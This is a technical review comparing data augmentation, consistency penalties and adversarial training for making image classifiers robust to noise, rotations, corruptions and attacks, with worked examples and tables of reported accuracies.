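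Finally, if the model will also receive clean inputs, the training data must include them. In the sensor example, training on an equal mix of clean and shifted inputs gives an error of 1 on both kinds, lower than the penalised line's error on either. The error cannot reach 0 unless the model has some sign of which sensor it has, because a reading of 2 could mean a true input of 2 from an accurate sensor or a true input of 1 from a faulty one.

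Images often contain such a sign, in which case a small share of either type may be enough. Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on a mixture of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse-noise images in training was almost zero. They attribute this to networks often being able to memorise rare training examples. The experiment mixed two corruptions, so it only suggests that a small share of clean images would also be enough.

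### Matching with few examples

Even when all these conditions hold, the designer has only a limited number of true inputs, and perturbing them does not add new ones. Clarysse and colleagues show that when there are few true inputs, training on the same kind and size of attack as in the test can increase the error under that attack.

They prove this for a linear classifier with more coordinates than examples. One of their simulations has 50 training examples, each with one informative coordinate, equal to +6 or −6 depending on the class, and 999 coordinates of noise. An attacker can shift the informative coordinate by up to ε, which is less than 6, so the shift never changes the correct class. Adversarial training moves the two classes closer together along the informative coordinate. With so few examples, the noise coordinates also separate the classes by chance, and the classifier relies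 on them more. With ε = 4.5 in training, the weight on the informative coordinate, relative to the others, falls to a quarter of its value under ordinary training. The classifier becomes less sensitive to the attack, but it makes so many more mistakes on clean inputs that its error under attack rises too.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs of water birds and land birds, where the attack darkened or brightened the bird. Adversarial training increased the error under attack when there were fewer than about 200 training images and reduced it when there were more. The result concerns attacks that weaken the information about the class, and the worst perturbation rather than a random one. Even so, it shows that training on the matching perturbation guarantees the right objective only on average over all inputs, and a small sample can represent that average badly.

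There is also a theoretical exception for large samples. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, shows that if one-way functions exist, some functions are impossible to learn efficiently from the test distribution but easy to learn from a different one. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The construction places a secret key in the answers to n special inputs out of 2ⁿ. A random sample almost never includes these inputs, but a training set made up of them reveals the key and with it the whole function. The case is artificial and depends on a limit on computation. It concerns which true inputs to train on, so it gives designers little reason to avoid training with a known perturbation kernel.

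### The cost on clean inputs

Augmentation can harm clean performance by shifting the average input, as in the offset sensor example. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* derives an upper limit on the clean error of linear models, and this limit rises with the shift. Classifiers can be less sensitive to the shift. For example, if training doubles every input, a linear model's weights halve, but the sign of its output, and so the predicted class, stays the same.

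Augmentation can also harm performance on clean data, even when every label is correct and the model can represent the true rule exactly. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) use a linear model with more weights than training examples to explain how this happens. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, and training selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

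In their three-dimensional example, suppose the correct answer is the first coordinate plus the third, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1, and the smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). If we add the perturbed copy (1, 1, 0), for which the correct answer is also 1, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest choice is 0.5 each. Training on the copy has improved the first weight from 0 to 0.5 but made the second wrong, since it was correctly 0 before.

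Whether this helps depends on the distribution of later clean inputs. Suppose their coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the average square is 1 for the first coordinate and 10 for the second. The expected squared error is then 1² × 1 = 1 without augmentation and 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.75 with it. The augmented model does worse on clean inputs even though it fits the perturbed copy and the copy's label was correct.

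Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the harm cannot occur in this kind of model if clean inputs vary equally and independently in all directions, or if the augmented data determine every weight. More data should therefore reduce the harm. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. Under other explanations, the harm persists even with unlimited data, either because the model is too simple to be both accurate and robust or because the perturbation is large enough to change the correct answer.

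Their remedy is robust self-training. An ordinarily trained model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and a new model then trains on both sets with perturbations. For linear regression without noise in the answers, they prove that the new model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and that its worst-case error equals its clean error. Neural networks also benefit, but the cost does not vanish:

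| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with the same unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

In a fair comparison, between models trained on the same images, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, not 7.9.

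Random augmentation can improve robustness without reducing clean accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on randomly rotated and shifted photographs, clean accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. Accuracy under the worst rotation and shift rose from 0.2% to 67.7%.

Later theory explains more of this variation. Lawrence and colleagues consider linear regression in which the correct answer does not change under a set of transformations, such as rotations. Training on all the transformed copies is equivalent to using only the features that the transformations leave unchanged. With n examples, d features, d₀ unchanged features and noise of variance σ² in the answers, augmentation reduces the expected clean error from σ²d/(n − d − 1) to σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1), if d < n − 1. With 100 examples and 20 features, of which 5 are unchanged, the error falls from 0.25σ² to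 0.05σ². Augmentation always helps in this setting because it removes features the model does not need.

When there are more features than examples, augmentation can do harm. A feature that changes under rotation may still help on clean data because it is strongly correlated with one that matters, but augmentation stops the model from using it. *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes* (Huang, Orbanz and Austern, 2022) similarly finds that augmentation can increase the uncertainty of a model's estimates, depending on the data, the type of estimate and the number of dimensions. For adversarially trained linear classifiers, *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) finds that clean and robust accuracy both depend on the attack's size and the ratio of examples to parameters, and that robust accuracy can fall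 and then rise again.

Lawrence and colleagues observed a large loss of this kind on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes in 40 categories. Although rotating a shape doesn't change its category, training on rotated shapes reduced accuracy on the original test shapes from 78.1% to 62.0%, while raising it on rotated ones from 16.9% to 62.4%. The loss was much smaller for handwritten digits when the rotations were multiples of 90 degrees. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 97.6% on upright digits and rose from 40.7% to 97.6% on rotated ones.

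Most shapes in ModelNet40 have a standard orientation, which carries some information about their category. To detect this before choosing an augmentation, Lawrence and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish original examples from randomly transformed ones. On ModelNet40 it was right 94% of the time, where 50% would mean that the original shapes had no preferred orientation. Molecules in another data set were just as easy to distinguish, yet augmentation improved most predictions about them, so a high score alone doesn't prove that augmentation will hurt. The researchers therefore also tested how well orientation alone predicts the label. It predicted the category of a ModelNet40 shape with 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, but provided almost no information about the properties of the molecules.

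## How do the two compare, alone and combined, when the perturbation can be generated?

The argument that a penalty can at best match augmentation assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In experiments, penalties have often done better than augmentation. In the best-controlled comparison, on rotated and shifted photographs, a consistency penalty beat augmentation by 15 percentage points when the test used the worst rotation and shift for each image. On random noise, where the test measures average performance, the advantage was only one to three points.

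Many comparisons also differ in more than the training method. A fair comparison uses the same kernel and number of perturbed inputs for both methods, tunes both equally, and evaluates models with similar clean accuracy.

### An analytic penalty against noisy copies

*Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* starts from a loss with two parts, the clean loss and the expected loss on noisy inputs. Instead of estimating the expected loss from noisy samples, the paper replaces it with the loss at the average output:

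minimise E[ ℓ(f(x), c) + α · ℓ(E[f(x + e)], c) ],

where the inner average is over the noise e, and α is the penalty's weight.

The average output is much easier to compute. The first layer of the network is linear, so Gaussian noise in the input gives each of its units a Gaussian value, with a mean m and a standard deviation s that follow from the weights. The network then sets negative values to zero. The average after this step is exactly

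m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian and φ its density. For example, a unit with m = 0 outputs 0 on the clean input, but averages 0.40 under noise with s = 1. The method feeds these averages through the remaining layers as if they were an ordinary input, which amounts to treating those layers as linear. This takes one extra forward pass and no noisy images.

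The loss at the average output is lower than the average loss. For small noise and two classes, the difference is the gradient penalty from Bishop's expansion, so the analytic penalty omits the term that makes noise training reduce sensitivity. In a linear model, the analytic penalty has no effect on the solution, because zero-mean noise leaves the average output unchanged. In a network, it acts only through the function's nonlinearity. This may be why the method could use noise with a standard deviation of up to 20 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

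The experiments used LeNet, a small image classifier, on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The augmented models trained with 2, 6, 11 or 21 noisy copies of each image. Noise training tends to lower clean accuracy, so the comparison included only models within 0.75 percentage points of an ordinary model's clean accuracy. The penalty was as robust as 21-fold augmentation on MNIST, twice as robust as the best augmented model on CIFAR-10, and about 5% more robust on CIFAR-100. With AlexNet, a larger network, the penalty improved robustness by 15% on CIFAR-10 and about 25% on CIFAR-100, but the comparison allowed a larger loss of clean accuracy, up to 4.8 points.

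Matching clean accuracy is essential because the paper defines robustness as the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under noise. A model that always predicts "cat" would score 100%. Even with matching, a wrong prediction counts as robust if noise doesn't change it. The tuning was also unequal. For LeNet, the penalty was tuned over 63 combinations of weight and noise level on each data set, while augmentation was tuned over 20 combinations of noise level and number of copies. This gives the penalty an advantage, so the results are better evidence that it stabilises predictions with little computation than that it beats well-tuned augmentation.

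### The same rotated images in the data or in the penalty

A cleaner test uses the same perturbed images both as training data and in a regulariser. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) did this in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, using rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width. They trained a standard network, ResNet-32, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits from street photographs.

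They trained their augmented models on a fresh random rotation and shift of each image. Their consistency penalty measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's predictions for the original and the transformed image. For predicted probabilities p and q, this divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all classes, and it is zero only when the predictions are identical. At test time they tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on every image and counted the image as an error if the network misclassified any version.

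| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, clean | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Augmentation | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Clean loss and consistency penalty | 89.3% | 73.5% | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| Augmentation and consistency penalty | 89.5% | 73.2% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial training | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
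| Adversarial training and consistency penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

Using the transformed photographs in the penalty instead of as training data raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.3% to 73.5%. Using them in both gave almost the same result. The penalty on random transformations did slightly better than adversarial training, which used the most harmful of ten random transformations, but adversarial training had higher clean accuracy.

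The amount of perturbed data does not explain the gain. Every method used 64 original images per step. Computing the penalty also requires the clean version of each image, so Yang and colleagues also trained the unpenalised models with 128 images per step and reported the better result. Labelled clean images don't explain the gain either, since the models that used labels only for transformed images did equally well. The researchers chose λ by worst-case accuracy on the test images, which favours the penalty. However, penalised models did better over a wide range of λ, and tuning is unlikely to account for 15 points.

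The worst-case test matters because a model can have a low average loss over transformations and still fail on a few of the 775 versions. Augmentation may still have the right objective for average performance, but the result shows that this objective leaves many rare failures and that a consistency penalty removes a good part of them.

Yang and colleagues also explain why the clean loss can be enough. Suppose the transformations divide all images into non-overlapping sets, and the network can represent any function that is constant on each set. Minimising the clean loss among those functions then also minimises the worst-case loss. If the correct answer is the same throughout each set, the restriction does not reduce clean performance. This argument assumes unlimited data, but it fits the SVHN results, where the digits already appear at various angles and the penalty raised clean accuracy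 above that of ordinary training.

The sensor that always reads 1 too high violates the first condition. Shifting a reading of 1 gives 2, and shifting 2 gives 3, so 2 is paired with both 1 and 3. Because the sets overlap, a model that is constant on every set has to give the same output everywhere. Consistency with the clean input is a good goal when the perturbed input still shows what the true input was, as with a tilted photograph, but a poor one when the same reading means different things with and without the perturbation.

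### A combined objective

A combined method trains on several perturbed copies of each input and also penalises disagreement among the predictions for them. For K copies, y₁ to y_K, the loss on one example is

(1/K) Σ ℓ(f(y_k), c) + λ · (average of KL(p(y_j) ‖ p(y_k)) over all pairs of different copies),

where p(y) is the set of predicted probabilities for y.

In a two-class problem, suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 90% on one copy and 60% on another. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.31, the same as if the model gave about 73% on both, so augmentation alone does not favour either case. The divergence is 0.27 for the uneven predictions and zero for the even ones, so with λ = 1 the total loss is 0.58 for the uneven predictions and 0.31 for the even ones. Under squared error, Leen's formula shows that augmentation already contains a consistency penalty with a weight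 of 1. The combined objective lets the designer increase that weight.

In *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, Botev, Bauer and De (2022) separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of using more copies. They used random crops and flips, with stronger colour changes and distortions for the last network in the table, and measured accuracy on ordinary test images. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

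| Network and data | One copy | Several copies | Several copies and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 (16 copies) | 74.1% | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| NF-ResNet-101, ImageNet (8 copies) | 78.2% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| NFNet-F0, ImageNet (8 copies) | 80.3% | 81.3% | 81.9% |

The extra copies account for about half of each gain and the penalty for the rest. Comparing the full method only with ordinary single-copy augmentation would have made the penalty's effect look about twice as large as it is. Botev and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and the length of training separately for each number of copies, so they did not mistake extra updates for an effect of the copies. Each of their ImageNet results comes from a single training run. The results also cover only clean accuracy, so they show that the penalty helps a model generalise, but not how much it helps on perturbed images.

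The same paper shows a risk of computing the loss from an average output, as the analytic penalty for Gaussian noise does. When Botev and colleagues averaged the raw output scores of the 16 copies and computed one loss from the average, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 64.3%. This loss only requires the average to be right, so a few confident predictions can make up for poor ones on the other copies. Adding the KL penalty brought accuracy back to 75.9%. Unlike the averaged loss, the analytic penalty also includes the clean loss, but it too does not directly limit how much individual predictions vary.

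Two earlier methods for images use perturbed copies only in the penalty. AugMix, from 2020, makes two altered versions of each image by mixing the results of random chains of operations, such as rotating, shearing and reducing the number of colours. As Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, describe it, AugMix minimises

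ℓ(f(x), c) + λ · JS(p(x), p(y₁), p(y₂)),

with λ = 12. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which takes the mean of the three predictions and averages the KL divergence of each prediction from that mean. It treats the clean image and its two copies alike and never becomes infinite, even if one prediction gives a class zero probability.

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis replace the mixed operations with Gaussian noise and use KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + e)) as the penalty. They draw the noise level at random for each copy, because a network trained on one fixed level can memorise it. They also train a network to classify images with the same noise, without the penalty. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on a standard benchmark of images with Gaussian noise.

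| Data | Ordinary, clean / noisy | Noise augmentation, clean / noisy | Consistency penalty, clean / noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% / 48.1% | 91.6% / 90.1% | 93.6% / 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% / 21.4% | 67.8% / 65.3% | 72.8% / 68.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 59.1% / 22.0% | 51.3% / 38.0% | 56.0% / 39.9% |

Either method raises accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images by more than 40 points, so nearly all the improvement comes from training with the noise, whichever method is used. The penalty's advantage over augmentation is larger on clean images, at 2 to 5 points. This comparison is less fair than the one with rotations, because the penalised network also learned from labelled clean images, while the augmented network saw only noisy ones. Training the augmented network on both would have given a better baseline and might have closed some of the gap.

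The weight of the penalty may explain more of it. For small noise, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis show that their penalty reduces to a weighted sum of squared gradients. With two classes, this is again the gradient term from Bishop's expansion. Noise training gives that term a weight of 1, whereas they set the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.2 or 0.3. Under this approximation, their method is a milder form of noise training, so it should preserve more clean accuracy. The noise in their experiments is probably too large for the approximation to be precise.

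### How much depends on the choice of augmentation

A consistency penalty needs perturbed copies, so a designer must also choose how to produce them. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIGOR* that this choice matters little. They trained agents to control simulated robots from camera images. Each agent compresses the image into an internal representation and plans by predicting how this representation will change. During training, VIGOR shifts every image slightly and overlays half of them with unrelated pictures. One penalty makes predictions that start from overlaid images match the representations of images that were only shifted. Another aligns the representations of the two versions of the same image.

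The tests used seven kinds of visual change that the agents had never seen, such as new backgrounds and lighting, so the overlay was a stand-in for the real perturbation. The table shows average scores on two movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and two object-handling tasks from Robosuite.

| Training | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 823 | 238 |
| Without either penalty | 627 | 79 |
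| With penalties, slight shifts only | 690 | 113 |
| With penalties, strong augmentation of every image | 399 | 149 |

Park and colleagues also replaced the overlay with random filters and with a method that hides part of the image's frequency content. The agents still did well, though the overlay did better than the random filters. All the replacements were strong augmentations too, and removing the strong augmentation cut the score on Robosuite by more than half, even with both penalties in place. The augmentation therefore contributes almost as much as the penalties do. Which strong augmentation a designer picks seems to matter less than having one, together with a penalty and a share of nearly clean images. This is a narrower conclusion than that of the researchers, who credit consistency rather than the choice of augmentation for the robustness.

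A penalty that works well alone can also become harmful when combined with augmentation. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, penalise

(∇²f + s·∇f)²,

where f is a single output, such as the predicted probability of a class, and ∇²f is the sum of its second derivatives. The vector s is the gradient of the logarithm of the training data's density, and points from an unusual input towards more typical ones. The s·∇f term therefore measures how much the output changes as the input becomes more or less typical. Computing it needs no perturbed copies, but it does need an estimate of s, which Kozyra and Reinert take from a diffusion model.

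They added this penalty to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that combines the clean loss with a consistency penalty on the most harmful perturbation. The attacks could change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 of its range. Without data augmentation, the penalty raised accuracy under attack by 7.4 points, from 22.0% to 29.4%. With random horizontal flips, the gain shrank to 1.3 points. With flips and random crops, the penalty reduced accuracy under attack by 8.7 points, from 34.4% to 25.7%, and clean accuracy by 12.2 points.

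Flips and crops alone added 12.4 points to accuracy under attack, more than the penalty did at its best, even though they are not the perturbation used in the test. A designer who compared methods only on unaugmented images would have adopted a penalty that makes the standard training procedure worse. Kozyra and Reinert used the same diffusion model throughout, and they suggest that this makes s wrong for cropped and flipped images. They note that their experiment can't rule out other causes, such as a penalty weight that is too high for augmented data.

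Their main CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that the conflict is avoidable. The network learned to classify cropped and flipped images, but the penalty used the originals. Clean accuracy rose from 89.3% to 92.2%, and accuracy on corrupted images rose from 73.4% to 81.8%. A plain Jacobian penalty reached 81.4% on the corrupted images, so most of that gain did not require knowledge of the data's density. The experiment used a different network and no attacks, so it doesn't show that the same change would help the adversarially trained models.

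### Augmentation as a fixed distribution

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, describe augmentation and adversarial training as versions of one problem. They begin with the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations δ, and rewrite it as the smallest number t for which

ℓ(f(x + δ), c) ≤ t for every allowed δ.

This replaces a maximum with infinitely many constraints. In the theory of optimisation, each constraint has a non-negative weight that reflects how much it matters to the solution. Here the weights for each example must add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over perturbations, q(δ|x, c). Adversarial training becomes

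minimise over f the maximum over q of E[ ℓ(f(x + δ), c) ], with δ drawn from q.

Here q, the distribution over perturbations, changes with the model, whereas ordinary augmentation fixes it before training. Under mild conditions, one best choice of q gives no probability to perturbations whose loss is below a cut-off μ, and gives each of the others a probability proportional to how far its loss exceeds μ.

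For example, suppose an input has three possible perturbations, with losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.4. Uniform augmentation gives an average loss of 0.67. With μ = 0, the probabilities are 5%, 25% and 70%, and the average rises to 1.11. With μ = 0.5, the most harmful perturbation gets all the probability, so the average equals the maximum loss of 1.4. Raising the cut-off μ moves training gradually from the average towards the worst case.

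Robey and colleagues call fixed distributions sub-optimal, which is true if the aim is to limit the worst-case loss. A fixed q can only underestimate that loss, and the gap can be large, as it is for the rotated photographs. But if the perturbations in deployment come from a known kernel T and the aim is good average performance, q = T is the right choice.

Robey and colleagues also minimise the worst-case loss subject to the clean loss staying at or below a chosen value, ρ, rather than minimising the usual weighted sum of clean and robust losses. It is easier to decide how much clean loss is acceptable than to choose a weight whose effect differs from task to task. This form also gives more useful guarantees about new data. It bounds the clean and worst-case losses separately, whereas a guarantee for a weighted sum allows one loss to be much worse than it was in training if the other is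 better. On CIFAR-10, their algorithm produced a classifier with more than 85% clean accuracy and more than 50% accuracy under attack.

### Computation and tuning

| Method | Extra computation in training | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, one fresh copy | Almost none beyond generating the copy | The kernel |
| Augmentation, K copies | K passes per original image | The kernel and K |
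| Consistency penalty | A pass for each copy, or almost none if training already uses several copies | The kernel, the divergence and λ |
| Analytic Gaussian penalty | One extra forward pass | The noise variance and α |
| Jacobian penalty | Gradients of gradients, about 1.3 times the training time with Hoffman and colleagues' approximation | λ |
| TASER | Second derivatives and an estimate of s, about 2.5 times the time of ordinary training | λ and the density model |
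| Adversarial training, ten steps | About five times the time of ordinary training | ε, the number of steps and their size |

The last two timings come from Kozyra and Reinert's experiments on a single type of graphics processor. The relative increase in training time depends on what the training procedure already does. When they added TASER to adversarial training, which was already slow, training took only about 1.2 times as long. The TASER timings also exclude training the density model. The K copies need not make each step slower if the total batch size is kept fixed by putting fewer original images in each batch, as Botev and colleagues did. Searching harder for harmful perturbations soon stops being worthwhile. When Yang and colleagues tried 20 candidate transformations per image instead of 10, training took about three times as long and worst-case accuracy barely improved.

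Tuning can require more computation than any of these steps. If a designer knows the exact kernel, single-copy augmentation has no robustness setting to tune, but a penalty still needs a value for λ. Trying five values of λ with a consistency penalty that doubles the time per step takes ten times as long as one run with augmentation. Published values of λ offer limited guidance because they range from 0.2 for Gaussian noise to 12 for AugMix and were used with different divergences and perturbations.

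Botev and colleagues recommend λ = 1 for the KL penalty, because the divergence and the cross-entropy loss are in the same units. In their tests, accuracy changed little over a range of values around 1 and fell only when λ was very large. A designer who already trains on several copies of each image can therefore add this penalty with little extra computation or tuning. A designer who uses only one copy should first test whether more copies give the same benefit.

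## What happens when the deployed perturbation is not the one trained on?

Augmentation usually also helps with perturbations that resemble the one trained on, but often gives no benefit on others. On some new perturbations, an augmented model does worse than one trained only on clean inputs. Consistency penalties seem to do less harm on new perturbations, though few experiments compare the two methods directly. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and the most striking failures date from 2018 and 2019, when researchers trained smaller networks on far fewer images than they do now.

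### Networks trained on a single distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a standard network, ResNet-50, from scratch on photographs in 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and bottle. They trained a separate network on each distortion, at a range of strengths. The distortions included low contrast, blurring, rotation, uniform noise (which shifts every pixel by a random amount) and salt-and-pepper noise (which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white). They also tested people in a laboratory, showing each image for a fifth of a second.

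Each network beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance (6.25%) on uniform noise, and vice versa, even though the two look much alike to a person. Across the other distortions, training on one slightly improved accuracy on another in a few cases and reduced it in others.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on more than one distortion. When they combined uniform noise with one other distortion in equal shares, accuracy rose on both and on a few distortions outside the training data. Longer training may explain most of this gain, because these networks trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100, and a network trained only on uniform noise also improved with 200 passes. The researchers also trained networks on every distortion except one of the two kinds of noise. These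 networks did well on all eight distortions in their training data, so they had enough capacity for many distortions at once. But they reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the noise left out, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

A similar test a year later had much better results. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to the CIFAR-10 photographs at five severities. They left out one corruption at a time and trained on the others. Accuracy on the omitted corruption was between 85% and 95% for the 13 they tested. On impulse noise, which is similar to salt-and-pepper noise, it was 90%, compared with 54% for an ordinary network.

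Several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. The CIFAR-10 corruptions were mild enough for an ordinary network to classify more than half of the images correctly. The networks also trained at the severity used in the test. Their training data included two other kinds of noise and several kinds of blur, so it usually contained corruptions similar to the one left out.

It is hard to tell by eye whether training on one perturbation will protect a network against another. Akbiyik (2019), in *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs*, trained small networks on five kinds of noise, adjusted to degrade the images by similar amounts. Gaussian, speckle and Poisson noise were largely interchangeable in training, but none of them protected against salt-and-pepper noise, plausibly because they change almost every pixel a little, whereas salt-and-pepper noise destroys only a few pixels.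 Yet in the CIFAR-10 experiments, training on Gaussian noise alone raised accuracy on impulse noise from 54% to 83%. Whether protection carries over therefore seems to depend on the images and the strength of the noise as well as its type.

### Measuring similarity

Mintun and colleagues proposed a way to measure similarity as a network registers it. They begin with a network trained on ordinary images and record the values in its last hidden layer, f̂(x), for each image x. A transformation t, such as a blur, is then described by the average change it causes in these values:

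f(t) = E[ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ].

Two transformations are similar if these averages are close together. To compare an augmentation scheme with a corruption, the researchers draw many random transformations a from the scheme and take the distance from the closest one to the average corruption c:

minimal sample distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖.

The minimal sample distance uses the closest sample because the experiment with impulse noise and motion blur showed that a small share of matching examples can be enough. In that experiment, the distance between the averages of the two distributions grew steadily as the share fell, so it did not predict the error. For example, suppose the corruption lies at 10 on a one-dimensional scale, and a scheme produces 10 once in every hundred samples and 0 otherwise. The averages are 9.9 apart, but the minimal sample distance is zero.

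The team tested the measure on 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine basic transformations, five geometric and four of colour. They trained a network with each scheme. For each CIFAR-10-C corruption, they then ranked the schemes by distance and by error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, where 1 means identical rankings. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it already varies so much between ordinary images.

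Some training augmentations resemble test corruptions in ways that are easy to miss. Several schemes overlay shifted copies of an image, which looks much like motion blur, and they reduced error on motion blur without including it. Researchers usually remove a benchmark's own corruptions from their training augmentations, but similar ones can remain and make a method look more general than it is.

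Mintun and colleagues tested how much this matters by creating 30 new corruptions and keeping the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the same benchmark. They adjusted the severities so that an ordinary network had about the same error rate on both sets. The table shows error rates for five augmentation methods, including AugMix. AutoAugment applies a mixture of transformations chosen for accuracy on clean images, Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, and DeepAugment distorts images by altering their representation inside another network.

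| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix improve on ordinary training by about the same amount (8.8 and 8.9 points), but on the dissimilar corruptions Patch Gaussian's advantage falls to 1.1 points and AugMix's only to 5.3. A broad mixture of transformations is more likely to include something similar to a new corruption. But the averages depend heavily on which corruptions a benchmark contains. Without two of the ten dissimilar corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have error rates of about 57%, almost the same as ordinary training.

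Researchers developed some of these methods to do well on ImageNet-C, so part of the decline may come from selecting whatever scored well there. AutoAugment, which its developers tuned for clean accuracy, declined the least. Five other robust models, which rely mainly on larger data sets or different architectures, showed no consistent decline. Mintun and colleagues recommend developing a method on one set of corruption types and keeping a dissimilar set for the final test.

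### Frequencies

Training on one corruption can harm performance on another, and Yin and colleagues explained why in terms of image frequencies. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry broad areas of light and shade and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Natural images are concentrated in the low frequencies, but Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it overwhelms the high ones. A network trained on this noise learns to rely on low frequencies. This makes it more vulnerable to fog and reduced contrast, which mostly alter low frequencies.

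| Training on CIFAR-10 | Shot noise | JPEG compression | Fog | Contrast | Average of all corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | 80% | 90% | 82% | 77% |
| Gaussian noise | 92% | 91% | 72% | 57% | 83% |
| Adversarial | 83% | 85% | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| AutoAugment | 78% | 81% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

Training with Gaussian noise gives a better average than ordinary training but worse results in fog. Someone who looked only at the average, in the last column, would therefore choose Gaussian noise even for a camera that often has to work in fog.

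Two further tests support the explanation. When the researchers added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network. When they removed high frequencies from the input of a network that had been trained without noise, it showed much the same pattern of gains and losses as noise training had produced.

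The account fails, however, when used to design an augmentation against fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%, although the network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily but needs the low ones to recognise anything. The result resembles the example of the sensor that always reads 1 too high, where a penalty matched the size of the offset but not its direction. The artificial noise matches the strength of fog at each frequency but not the way the frequencies combine into a haze. A penalty built from the same strengths would probably have the same weakness.

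More varied training works better. AutoAugment gave the highest average in the table even with its brightness and contrast changes removed, and it was worse than ordinary training on only one corruption. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) added individual waves to AugMix's operations, which greatly reduced the network's sensitivity at all frequencies.

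### Adversarial training against a different attack

Adversarial training guards against the worst perturbation within a budget, but the budget also specifies a type of perturbation, so the robustness may not generalise to other types. An L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel, an L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and an L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, which lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels.

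In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues tested networks trained against these three types, against elastic deformations that bend the image, and against changes to its JPEG representation. They used several sizes of each, for 32 attacks in total, on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Training against large elastic deformations generally improved accuracy on large deformations and reduced it on every other type of attack. Training against L2 attacks carried over better than training against L∞ attacks, with slightly lower accuracy on L∞ attacks and higher accuracy on all the others.

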